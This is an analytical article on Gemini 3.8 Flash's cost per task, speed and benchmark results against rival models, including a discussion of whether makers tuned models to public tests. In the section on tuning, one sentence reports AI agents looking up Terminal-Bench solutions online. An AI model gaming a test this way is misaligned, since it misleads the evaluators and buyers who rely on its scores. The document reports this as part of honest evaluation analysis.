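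AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam contain about 90% of the index's tasks and questions, so extra reasoning on them quickly adds to the total. They make up only 24% of the weighted average per task. The three agentic evaluations have less than 5% of the tasks but half the weight.

The figures can be roughly reconciled by assuming that output on the other four tests did not change. 3.8 Flash would then have to write about 5,900 more tokens per question on the two large exams and 19,400 more per agentic task. The exams would add 48 million tokens to the total and the agentic tasks 8 million, which together make up the observed increase of 56 million. In the weighted average, however, the exams would add only 1,400 tokens per task and the agentic tests 9,700, which together give the 30%.

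The real increases may have been distributed differently, but most of the extra 56 million tokens almost certainly went into short questions. If they had all gone into the 406 agentic tasks, each task would have used 138,000 more tokens, and the weighted average would have more than doubled. In this estimate, the 48 million extra exam tokens would add $180 to the cost of the whole run but only half a cent to the cost per task.

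### What lower effort saves

The rise of about 40% compares the two Gemini models at high effort. Artificial Analysis also measured lower settings:

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 52 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 57 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | $0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | $0.40 |
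| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 |

At medium effort, 3.8 Flash costs almost the same per task as 3.7 Flash did at high effort and scores one point more, so existing customers could keep their costs about level by moving down one setting. Most of the new model's improvement came from spending more. There was no clear gain at the cheap end, where 3.8 Flash at low effort and 3.7 Flash at medium effort are within two cents and one point of each other.

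Going from low to medium adds five points for 17 cents, and going from medium to high adds two more for another 17 cents. On Fable, the last step, from xhigh to max, adds one point for $1.04, nearly twice the cost of an average task on Gemini.

### Why a fast model still takes 2.5 minutes

Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3.8 Flash at about 300 output tokens per second. An average task uses 48,000 tokens, which would take about 2 minutes and 40 seconds to generate at that speed. The reported time per task was slightly shorter, at 2.5 minutes.

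Part of the difference may come from the units. Each company divides text into tokens differently, and providers bill for their own tokens, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* measures speed in OpenAI's tokens. If 48,000 of Google's tokens correspond to 45,000 of OpenAI's, the calculation gives exactly 2.5 minutes. Rounding could also explain some of the difference.

A fast model can still take a long time if it writes a lot. Fable 5.1 at medium effort took 2.1 minutes per task, less than Gemini at high effort. Gemini at low effort took 0.8 minutes.

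The time per task can also change while the model stays the same, because providers' speeds vary. In August, Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3.7 Flash at about 340 tokens per second and 1.7 minutes per task. By 2 September, the time per task had risen to 2.2 minutes. If its token use had not changed, the model was running about a quarter more slowly than at its release. 3.8 Flash took only 14% longer per task than the September figure for 3.7 Flash, though nearly 50% longer than the August one.

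These times cover only token generation. Artificial Analysis leaves out the wait before each response begins and other overhead, such as the time a program takes to run. In agentic work, this overhead can take far longer than generation. A coding agent that runs a five-minute test suite four times adds at least 20 minutes to its user's wait, however fast the model generates tokens.

The model reasons before it answers, so even a single answer involves a noticeable wait. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reported an average wait of 22.75 seconds before the answer began, and 16 minutes of generation per task on the harder index then in use.

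## When is the cheaper model the better buy?

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the better buy unless each failed task takes a person more than a few minutes to fix, in which case a stronger model is worth the higher price. But some models came close to Gemini's score for less money, and Gemini's price doubles in January 2027.

### The cost frontier

Artificial Analysis plots each model's index score against its cost per task. A model is on the cost frontier, or Pareto frontier, if every other model that scores at least as high costs more. Customers who care only about score and cost can ignore models that are not on the frontier.

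GPT-5.6 Terra was not the best buy even at the start. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort level of Terra, some level of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost or scored the same for less.

Gemini was on the frontier at release because Artificial Analysis found no cheaper model at its level. It scored 59 at $0.58 per task. Sol at xhigh effort and Grok 4.6 at medium effort also scored 59, but both cost more. Two days later, the index changed and Gemini was no longer on the frontier.

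Sol at max effort, however, just missed the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 at the same score of 61 for $0.84 per task, 11 cents less than Sol.

A model on the frontier isn't necessarily a bargain. The Chinese company Z.ai had models on either side of Gemini. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 57 for $0.09, and the larger GLM-5.3 scored 60 for $0.68 according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A customer who sent one task in six to the small model and the rest to the large one would also have paid an average of $0.58, and would have scored about 59.5.

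### What each extra point costs

GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scores two index points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash and costs $0.37 more per task. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort scores seven points higher than Gemini and costs $3.11 more per task. Over 1,000 tasks, the extra cost is $370 for Sol and $3,110 for Fable.

The table compares these steps with the other options above Gemini at high effort:

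| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Extra points | Extra cost | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, max | 60 | $0.68 | 1 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 61 | $0.84 | 2 | $0.26 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 61 | $0.95 | 2 | $0.37 | $0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.34 | 4 | $1.76 | $0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 | 6 | $2.14 | $0.36 |
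| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.69 | 7 | $3.11 | $0.44 |

The scores are rounded, which matters most in the top rows. GLM-5.3's real lead over Gemini could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8 points, which may be too small to notice in practice.

Dividing the whole score by the cost gives a much less useful number, because it mostly reflects how cheap a model is. Gemini gets about 102 points per dollar, Sol 64 and Fable 18, but GLM-5.3 Flash gets 633, and Gemini itself gets 217 at low effort. A useless program that declined every AA-Omniscience question and guessed on GPQA Diamond would score about 5.5 on the index. If it cost a tenth of a cent per task, it would get 5,500 points per dollar.

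The ratio is also misleading because points can't be added together. Two answers from a model that scores 30 aren't equivalent to one answer from a model that scores 60.

Comparisons based on list prices also leave out how many tokens each model uses. Tunguz (2025), an investor writing about an earlier generation of models, compared composite test scores with the price of output tokens, which was 8.3 times as high for Claude Opus 4.5 as for Gemini 3 Flash. In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash's heavier token use cancelled out most of its price advantage over Sol.

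### A break-even example

For a customer, the full cost of a task includes the cost of fixing failures:

Expected cost = price of the attempt + chance of failure × cost of repairing a failure

This example uses invented success rates of 70% for Gemini, 75% for Sol and 85% for Fable. The prices are the measured costs per task, and F is the dollar cost of repairing one failure.

- Gemini costs 0.58 + 0.30 × F
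- Sol costs 0.95 + 0.25 × F
- Fable costs 3.69 + 0.15 × F

Sol costs $0.37 more than Gemini and fails 5 percentage points less often, so it pays off when F is above 0.37 ÷ 0.05 = $7.40. Fable beats Gemini when F is above 3.11 ÷ 0.15, or about $21, but Sol is still cheaper than Fable until F reaches 2.74 ÷ 0.10 = $27.40. Above that, Fable is the cheapest of the three.

| Cost of repairing a failure | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
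|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | **$1.18** | $1.45 | $3.99 |
| $10 | $3.58 | **$3.45** | $5.19 |
| $20 | $6.58 | **$5.95** | $6.69 |
| $50 | $15.58 | $13.45 | **$11.19** |

If the person who repairs the failures costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, Gemini is the best choice when a repair takes up to about 7 minutes, Sol when it takes up to 27 minutes, and Fable when it takes longer. A support email sorted into the wrong folder probably takes less than 7 minutes to fix, and a faulty change to a payment system more than 27.

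The result depends heavily on the gap between the success rates. If Sol succeeded 72% of the time instead of 75%, it would be a better buy than Gemini only above $18.50. If it succeeded no more often than Gemini, it would never be the better buy.

Customers who can detect failures automatically, for instance by running a program's tests, can also try Gemini first and send only the failures to Fable. If Fable solves everything that Gemini solves and half of what Gemini fails, the combined success rate is 85%, the same as Fable alone, but the average price falls from $3.69 to $1.69 (0.58 + 0.30 × 3.69). With these invented rates, the combination is cheaper than any of the three models alone once a repair costs more than about $7.40. This works only if the checks cost little and catch nearly all the failures.

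### Why index scores can't replace success rates

The index scores of 59, 61 and 66 cannot serve as percentages in the formula, because an index score is not a share of tasks completed. Using them that way would give meaningless thresholds, with Sol paying off against Gemini above $18.50 and Fable above about $44.

The index also averages very different kinds of work. Gemini scored 76.3 on the two coding tests combined and 45 on banking tasks. A software company and a bank would need to use different success rates, and their costs per task would differ too.

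A higher index score may make little difference on a particular job. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, gave models 21 small programming tasks, with three attempts at each, and checked the results with hidden tests. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 52 of its 63 attempts, or 83%, at about five cents per attempt. Grok 4.6 had scored four points higher on the index and also passed 83%, but it cost about 15 times as much. Since the two models failed equally often, Grok would not be worth its higher price on work like this, however much each failure cost to repair.

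Even that result is uncertain, because 63 attempts leave a statistical error of about five percentage points for each model. To distinguish a 70% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence, a customer would need about 640 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if both models attempted the same tasks. At the measured costs, a 640-task test of both Gemini and Sol would cost about $1,000 in total. A company that plans to run hundreds of thousands of tasks can easily justify that, but one with a few thousand probably can't. The smaller company could save more by reading a few dozen results from each model to look for failures that would be expensive to fix.

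### Cheaper rivals at release

At release, several models and settings scored within a few points of Gemini at a similar or lower cost. The table lists them by score, with approximate costs where the September figure is an estimate.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 51 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 52 | about $0.04 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 52 | $0.24 |
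| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 56 | about $0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, max | 57 | $0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 57 | $0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 57 | about $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 57 | $0.53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 58 | about $0.20 to $0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 59 | about $0.59 |

**GLM-5.3 Flash** is the strongest rival on price. It cost less than a sixth as much as Gemini at high effort and scored two points lower. If its success rate were two percentage points below Gemini's, it would still be cheaper unless repairing a failure cost more than about $24. Its weights are also open, so anyone can download and run it.

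Gemini's main advantage over GLM-5.3 Flash is speed. Eden AI, which sells access to many companies' models, cites measured speeds of roughly 50 tokens per second for GLM and about 300 for Gemini. At those speeds, the 48,000 tokens of an average Gemini task would take GLM 16 minutes to generate and Gemini less than three. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* also calls the model "notably slow per task" and gives an average of 42.7 minutes per task on a later, harder version of the index. This rules GLM out for many jobs in which a person is waiting, though it hardly matters for work that runs overnight.

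**GPT-5.6 Terra** was the model most clearly a worse buy than Gemini. Gemini matched its score at medium effort for 12 cents less, and at high effort scored two points more for five cents more. Gemini was also faster. Terra ran at 104 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Terra* and took 3.3 minutes per task at max effort, compared with 2.5 for Gemini at high.

**GPT-5.6 Luna** matched the score of Gemini's lowest setting at a much lower cost. The table's cost figure for Luna is its July cost of $0.21 per task, adjusted for the 80% price cut that followed. Gemini was again faster, taking 0.8 minutes per task at low effort, compared with 2.6 for Luna at max. For customers who need even less capability, Willison (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 50 for about three cents per task.

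**Sol at lower effort** was a closer match for Gemini than it appears from the headline figures. Its September costs are known for only two settings, $0.18 at low and $0.95 at max, but Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Sol's cost at every setting on version 4.3 of the index, from $0.26 at low to $1.99 at max. If the costs in between were spaced in the same proportions in September, Sol cost about $0.29 at medium, $0.42 at high and $0.59 at xhigh.

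Those estimates put Sol's cost within about a cent of Gemini's wherever the two had the same score. They are too rough to show which was cheaper, but they suggest that most of Gemini's 37-cent advantage came from comparing it with Sol's most expensive setting. A customer who needed only a score of 59 could have used either model for about the same cost.

Gemini generates tokens about four times as fast as Sol, but it also uses about three times as many. At max effort, Sol would take roughly 3.4 minutes to generate its 15,000 tokens per task, less than a minute longer than Gemini. At xhigh, Sol uses about 30% fewer tokens than at max and would probably finish about as quickly as Gemini. For customers who need a score of 59, Gemini's clearest remaining advantage over Sol is that it accepts audio and video. Sol accepts only text and images, but it has a higher setting for difficult tasks.

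**Fable at low effort** may have been either cheaper or more expensive than Gemini. It generated about as many tokens over the whole index as Sol did at medium effort. Fable's prices are 2.5 times Sol's for fresh input, cache writes and output, but about 0.6 times Sol's for cache reads. If the two models used similar amounts of each token type, Fable cost between $0.20 and $0.75 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Fable's speed at max effort as 66 tokens per second, less than a quarter of Gemini's. Customers who already use Fable for hard problems could try its low setting on easier ones before adding a second supplier.

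### The price rise in January 2027

When Google doubles Gemini 3.8 Flash's token prices on 1 January 2027, the same usage will cost about $1.16 per task at high effort, $0.82 at medium and $0.48 at low. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.95 per task at max effort and scored two points higher.

At those prices, Gemini would no longer be close to the September frontier. Grok 4.6 scores four points more than Gemini at medium effort and would cost two cents more. In the break-even example, Gemini would cost more than Sol and fail more often, so Sol would be the better choice at any repair cost. Fable would be a better buy than Gemini at repair costs above about $17, instead of $21.

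The comparison with Sol also depends on OpenAI's prices, which the company guaranteed only until 21 November. At the July rates, a task on Sol would cost about $1.26, and Gemini would still be ten cents cheaper.

Customers who mostly ask single questions may also keep some of the saving, because the full index run consists mostly of such questions. At January prices, that run would cost about $1,650 on Gemini, still 18% less than the $2,017 it cost on Sol in September.

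As of late November, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* still listed 31 December as the last day of the discount, which Google pays as credits worth half of what the customer spends. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash will also double in price when the discount ends, so switching back to either won't avoid the increase.

Customers who can wait for their results can avoid it. Google charges half the standard rate for its Batch and Flex services and 1.8 times the standard rate for Priority. Applied to the September usage at high effort, those rates give:

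| Service | Cost per task until 31 December 2026 | Cost per task from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch or Flex | $0.29 | $0.58 |
| Standard | $0.58 | $1.16 |
| Priority | $1.04 | $2.09 |

A customer who moves from Standard to Flex in January will therefore pay the same as before. Customers who need Google to process requests in a particular region pay 10% more than the standard rate, both before and after the increase. Google's charge for web searches, $14 per 1,000 after a free monthly allowance, will stay the same, so the total bill for a task with many searches will rise but won't double.

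Google also sells a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, the same as 3.8 Flash will cost in January. Hydrogen's cache reads cost $0.075 per million tokens, half the January price for 3.8 Flash. However, Google will start charging $1.875 per million tokens for Hydrogen's cache writes on 12 January. Long agentic tasks consist mostly of cache reads, so Hydrogen could be cheaper for them if it uses about as many tokens as 3.8 Flash. Customers using 3.8 Flash have good reason to test Hydrogen before the discount ends.

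## Does it approach the performance of costlier models, as Google says?

Google's claim holds for many tasks with a clear goal and a moderate number of steps, including much programming work. It fails for long, varied jobs and for producing finished office work. In Google's launch table, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat or came close to both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ten of fourteen tests. On three others, at least one of those two models beat it by a wide margin.

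### What would make the claim true

Google describes the model as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models". That can be true even if Gemini scores lower than those models and sometimes falls well short of them, and Google doesn't say how close is close enough. A reasonable standard is for Gemini to come within three percentage points of the better flagship on at least half of a fair selection of tests, with every model tested under similar conditions.

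Google also makes two narrower claims that are easier to check. It says Gemini beats "most larger frontier models" on the coding test DeepSWE at a fraction of the cost, and that it beats other frontier models on a finance test and a legal test.

### The launch table

Google published its results as an image. The figures below come from Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), which transcribes the image line by line. They match the figures for the same table in Zeeb's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (2026). The last column shows how far Gemini is ahead of or behind the better of the two flagships.

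| Test | What it covers | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, difficult for humans | Analysis of biological data | 56.5% | 49.4% | 44.7% | +7.1 |
| LVBench | Questions about long videos | 87.8% | 75.4% | 82.1% | +5.7 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Complex legal work | 10.0% | 6.7% | 2.5% | +3.3 |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Work of a financial analyst | 61.4% | 58.6% | 53.8% | +2.8 |
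| LABBench2 | Biology research tasks | 86.2% | 84.2% | 82.1% | +2.0 |
| HLE-Verified | Hard academic questions | 54.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% | +0.4 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about complex charts | 86.2% | 83.7% | 85.8% | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Computing tasks done by typing commands | 89.4% | 89.1% | 88.8% | +0.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Changes to existing programs | 73.7% | 74.0% | 72.7% | −0.3 |
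| BioMysteryBench, solvable by humans | Analysis of biological data | 88.8% | 90.1% | 79.5% | −1.3 |
| GDP.pdf | Understanding of expert PDF documents | 35.0% | 37.0% | 40.0% | −5.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 59.0% | 75.4% | 62.6% | −16.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Longer and more varied terminal tasks | 19.1% | 51.8% | 37.3% | −32.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Reports, spreadsheets and other work files | 1,545 Elo | 1,824 Elo | 1,710 Elo | −279 Elo |

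Google's claim holds on a simple count. Gemini leads on eight rows and trails by at most 1.3 points on two more. Any cutoff for "close" between 1.3 and 5 points gives the same count, because no gap falls in that range.

The table also includes two mid-priced models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini beats each of them in thirteen of the fourteen rows, losing to Sonnet 5 only on GDPval-AA and to Terra only on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both cost more than twice as much per token as Gemini, so Google could have made a stronger claim about models in that price range.

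Google left out Claude Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only a day before Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may explain its absence, but Fable 5 had been out since June. Opus 5 is a reasonable substitute. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on GDPval-AA and tied with Sol for first place on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents.

If the table had included Fable 5.1, Gemini would still have beaten it on DeepSWE, where Anthropic's own figure for Fable was 67.4%, more than six points below Gemini's. But Fable would have led on GDPval-AA with 1,853, and its official score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 57.9%, three times Gemini's.

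Google's comparison combines scores from several sources rather than from side-by-side runs of all the models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, used Google's methodology page to trace the rivals' scores, which are the figures their makers reported unless Google notes otherwise. Google used public leaderboards for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis' ratings for GDPval-AA. It copied Opus 5's OSWorld score from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1. Google's table doesn't give Gemini's effort level or the harness for each test.

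### Where Gemini matches the flagships

DeepSWE, which tests changes to existing programs, is the best evidence for Google's claim. Gemini, Opus 5 and Sol score within 1.3 points of each other on it, and Gemini is much cheaper. MindStudio puts the cost per task at about $2.40 for Gemini, roughly a fifth of the $11 to $12 for Opus 5.

Gemini's leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and HLE-Verified are too small to mean anything. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so Gemini's 0.3-point lead is about a quarter of one task. On HLE-Verified, a checked edition of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini leads by 0.4 points, but each score would have a sampling error of about one point even if the benchmark kept all 2,158 of the original's text questions.

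Gemini 3.8 Flash is level with Opus 5 and Sol on the hard academic questions in HLE-Verified. It is probably still well behind Fable 5.1, which led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 11 points on the original HLE. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists scores on that exam of 45.4% for 3.8 Flash and 45.7% for 3.7 Flash, so the upgrade did not narrow the gap.

The lead on LVBench is large because Sol doesn't accept video and presumably worked from still frames. Video input is an advantage for a customer with hours of recordings to search, but the lead is weak evidence of how the models reason.

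Gemini's most impressive biology result is on the problems that human experts found difficult. It scored 13 points higher there than 3.7 Flash, the largest gain among the results Google reports as percentages. The biology figures come from the models' makers, so they are weaker evidence than the finance and terminal results, which outside testers also measured.

### Where it falls well short

Gemini trails Opus 5 by 279 points on GDPval-AA, so the test's judge can be expected to prefer Gemini's files to Opus 5's only about 17% of the time. It can be expected to prefer them to Sol's about 28% of the time. GDPval-AA accounts for roughly 1.7 of the 2.2 points by which Sol led Gemini on the September Intelligence Index.

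OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long workflows in which the model operates a computer as a person would. The scores in Google's table include partial credit for unfinished workflows. Opus 5 scores 75.4% by that measure, but its best result is 44.3% when only complete success counts, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which also lists results from other tests.

How far Gemini trails Opus 5 on OSWorld is uncertain. Meta's launch table for Muse Spark 1.3 lists Opus 5 at 68.3%, which would cut its lead over Gemini from 16 points to nine. Gemini is less than four points behind Sol in either case, so it does approach one of the two flagships on computer use.

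Gemini's loss on GDP.pdf is less severe. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every requirement, and even Sol does so on 40% of tasks. Gemini trails it by five points, which means one more failure in every twenty tasks.

Gemini's worst result is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it solves 19.1% of tasks on the official leaderboard, 18 points below Sol. The margin of error is 3.4 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. The tasks run longer than those in version 2.1 and cover more kinds of work. According to Terminal-Bench, a model may have to produce chip designs, formal proofs, music scores or engineering drawings. Some tasks involve several connected machines.

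Gemini's low token price is also less help here than it appears. Its run used 17.2 billion tokens and cost $1,800, while Sol's used 4.4 billion and cost $2,500. The percentages fit five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, or 330 attempts in all. On that basis:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Share solved | Cost per solved attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $5.50 | 19.1% | $29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7.60 | 37.3% | $20 |
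| Claude Opus 5 | $18.50 | 53.9% | $34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $18.80 | 57.9% | $32 |

At these measured rates, the break-even formula makes Sol a better buy than Gemini when a failure costs more than about $12 to repair, and Fable a better buy than Gemini when it costs more than about $34. A person could easily need hours to finish one of these tasks, so Gemini would rarely be the right choice for this kind of work.

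### How the harness changes the score

Gemini has at least four different scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Google's launch table gives 89.4%, and Google Cloud's guide gives 90.8%. Artificial Analysis' combined coding score implies about 86%, if Gemini's SciCode result matched its predecessor's. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives the lowest score, 81.3%.

Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran all the models below in the same harness, Terminus 2 from the Terminal-Bench team. This makes its ranking fairer than one that combines figures from different model makers.

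| Model | Google's launch table | Vals AI | Difference | Vals AI's cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 85.8% | −3.0 | $1.02 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not listed | 85.0% | – | $3.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 84.6% | −4.5 | $0.89 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.4% | 81.3% | −8.1 | $1.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.4% | 77.5% | −9.9 | $0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8% | 77.5% | −8.3 | $1.02 |
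| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.4% | 74.5% | −5.9 | $0.53 |

Gemini drops from first place to fourth but stays within five points of the leader. The percentages are consistent with three attempts per task, and with so few attempts, the 4.5-point gap between Gemini and Sol could partly be luck. "Approaching" is still a fair description of the scores.

The cost contradicts Google's claim. Gemini cost about 50% more per attempt than Sol and 73% more than Opus 5, because it used 3.7 million tokens while Sol used 342,000. Gemini was cheaper on DeepSWE but more expensive here, although both are coding tests.

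Other models' scores depend on the harness too. OpenAI reported 88.0% for the older GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) notes that the model scores 81% to 83% in the harness Anthropic used. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores about five points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2, and Fable 5 scores nearly three points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code.

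A model doesn't always score higher in its maker's own harness. In Vals AI's runs on the same tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 57.3% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.4% in Terminus 2, a difference of 19 points. The Codex attempts took less than half as long, so the model may have been reasoning at a lower setting.

Companies don't always report higher scores for their own models than independent testers do. Google Cloud's guide lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 38.1% on τ³-Banking, while Artificial Analysis measured 45%. Marie found that Sol's score on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows, is 19.6% in Anthropic's table and 46.7% in Meta's. Gaps this large are more likely to come from different versions, tools or scoring rules than from a company exaggerating its own results.

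### Finance, law and users' votes

Gemini's finance result has outside support. Vals AI runs the Finance Agent test itself, and Gemini's score of 61.44% ranks first among 58 models, according to Tabbit. That score includes partial credit. When an answer must pass every check, Gemini scores 49.69% and ranks second, so an analyst who used it would still find something missing or wrong in about half of its answers.

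Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model that Google left out of its table, scored less than a point below Gemini on partial credit. Gemini had larger leads over the two flagships, at 2.8 points over Opus 5 and 7.6 over Sol.

On Harvey's legal test, Gemini also beats the flagships in the table, but it completes only one task in ten. A law firm would have to check and correct nearly all of its work, as it would with Opus 5 or Sol. Google's statement that Gemini beats "other frontier models" is true of the models it chose to show, but Muse Spark 1.2 reportedly led this test with 25.42%, two and a half times Gemini's score.

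Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by its users' votes. On 3 September, Tabbit found that Gemini at high effort ranked 7th there for text, 14th for agent tasks and 18th for web development. Ranks don't show how large the gaps between models are, and several places may belong to versions of the same model, but the better rank for text fits the pattern in Google's table, where Gemini does better on questions than on long agent jobs. The poor rank for web development is harder to reconcile with its DeepSWE score. One possible reason is that voters judge how a page looks and works, while DeepSWE tests whether a change to a program is correct.

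### Was the model tuned to public tests?

Critics call it "benchmaxxing" when a company optimizes a model for well-known tests more than for real work. The company can train the model on the test questions or close copies of them, or try many harnesses and settings and publish the best result. Marie complains mainly about the second practice, at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as well as Google. A company may search for the best setup for its new model, then compare the result with older or less carefully prepared scores for its rivals.

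Gemini scored 89.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 19.1% on version 4.0, which at first glance suggests that Google may have tuned the model to the older tasks. Version 2.1 had been public since May, and its tasks are older still, while version 4.0 appeared in August, shortly before Gemini's release.

But every model's score fell. The next table takes version 2.1 scores from Vals AI, because the makers' setups differ, and version 4.0 scores from the official leaderboard.

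| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 4.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 57.9% | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 62.9% | 35.8% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 53.9% | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 44.5% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8% | 37.3% | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.5% | 21.5% | 56 |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.3% | 20.3% | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.0% | 17.3% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5% | 12.4% | 62 |
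| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.3% | 19.1% | 62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77.5% | 11.2% | 66 |

The two Gemini models are at the bottom, but Luna and Sonnet 5 fell by almost exactly as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost between 56 and 66 points. Either all three companies tuned their smaller models to the old test, or the new test is much harder for models of this class.

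The second explanation, which doesn't require misconduct, is that a modest difference between models on short tasks can become a very large one on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99.5% of the time and another 99%. They would finish a 20-step job without an error 90% and 82% of the time, respectively, and a 200-step job 37% and 13% of the time.

Speed may also have helped Gemini on the older test. Vals AI runs version 2.1 with a time limit, which favors a model that can generate 300 tokens a second and try several approaches. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, so slow models have more time to work. This could explain why GLM-5.3 Flash, a very slow model, was 18 points behind Gemini on the old test and 17 points ahead on the new one.

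The harness probably lowered Gemini's score too. On the version 4.0 leaderboard, Gemini ran in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, while the Claude and GPT models ran in Claude Code and Codex. On version 2.1, the official leaderboard shows differences of about three to five points between harnesses. Marie cites a larger effect, from researchers who raised an older GPT-4 model's score by 10.7 points with a better harness. Even a gain of that size would leave Gemini well behind Sol and further behind Opus 5.

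Some evidence suggests that Gemini's progress was real. Between 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, its score rose from 11.2% to 19.1% on version 4.0, which was only weeks old. On the older version 2.1, Vals AI measured a gain of just under four points. If Google had mainly tuned the new model to familiar tasks, the gain should have been larger on the older test.

None of this rules out the possibility that Google's models were tuned to public benchmarks, whose solutions do leak. The Terminal-Bench team found agents looking up solutions online in version 2.0, and it removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. Google also doesn't say which tests it used in the AI loops that refined the 3.8 models. If they included public benchmarks or close imitations, some tuning would be likely, even if unintended.

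Tuning is therefore possible but unproven, and the drop in scores between the two versions is weak evidence for it. The later versions of the Intelligence Index are a better check because they rely more on private questions. It matters more to a buyer that a high score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 no longer predicts much about long jobs. Fable 5 and Gemini were less than a point apart on the old test, but Fable 5 solved more than twice as many of the new tasks as Gemini did.

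### Verdict by type of task

Google's claim is accurate as worded, because Gemini often approaches the performance of two of the costlier models. It would be misleading as a description of Gemini's general ability, because Gemini doesn't approach them on much of the work for which companies pay flagship prices, such as long agent jobs and finished documents.

| Type of task | Gemini 3.8 Flash compared with Opus 5 and Sol |
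|---|---|
| Changes to an existing program | About equal |
| Short terminal tasks | Close, probably slightly behind |
| Long, varied terminal tasks | Far behind both |
| Operating a computer | Close to Sol, clearly behind Opus 5 |
| Reports, spreadsheets and other office files | Clearly behind both |
| Expert PDF documents | Somewhat behind both |
| Financial analysis | Ahead of both |
| Legal work | Ahead of both, but all three usually fail |
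| Hard academic questions | About equal |
| Charts | About equal |
| Long videos | Ahead of both |
| Biology research | Equal or slightly ahead, on the makers' own figures |

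## Did the result hold when the index and the models changed?

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost its advantage within three weeks. On the version of the index in use by 22 September, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort scored one point more than Gemini and cost a third less per task. By November, on a still harder version, even Claude Fable 5.1 at its lowest setting scored higher and cost less than Gemini at its highest.

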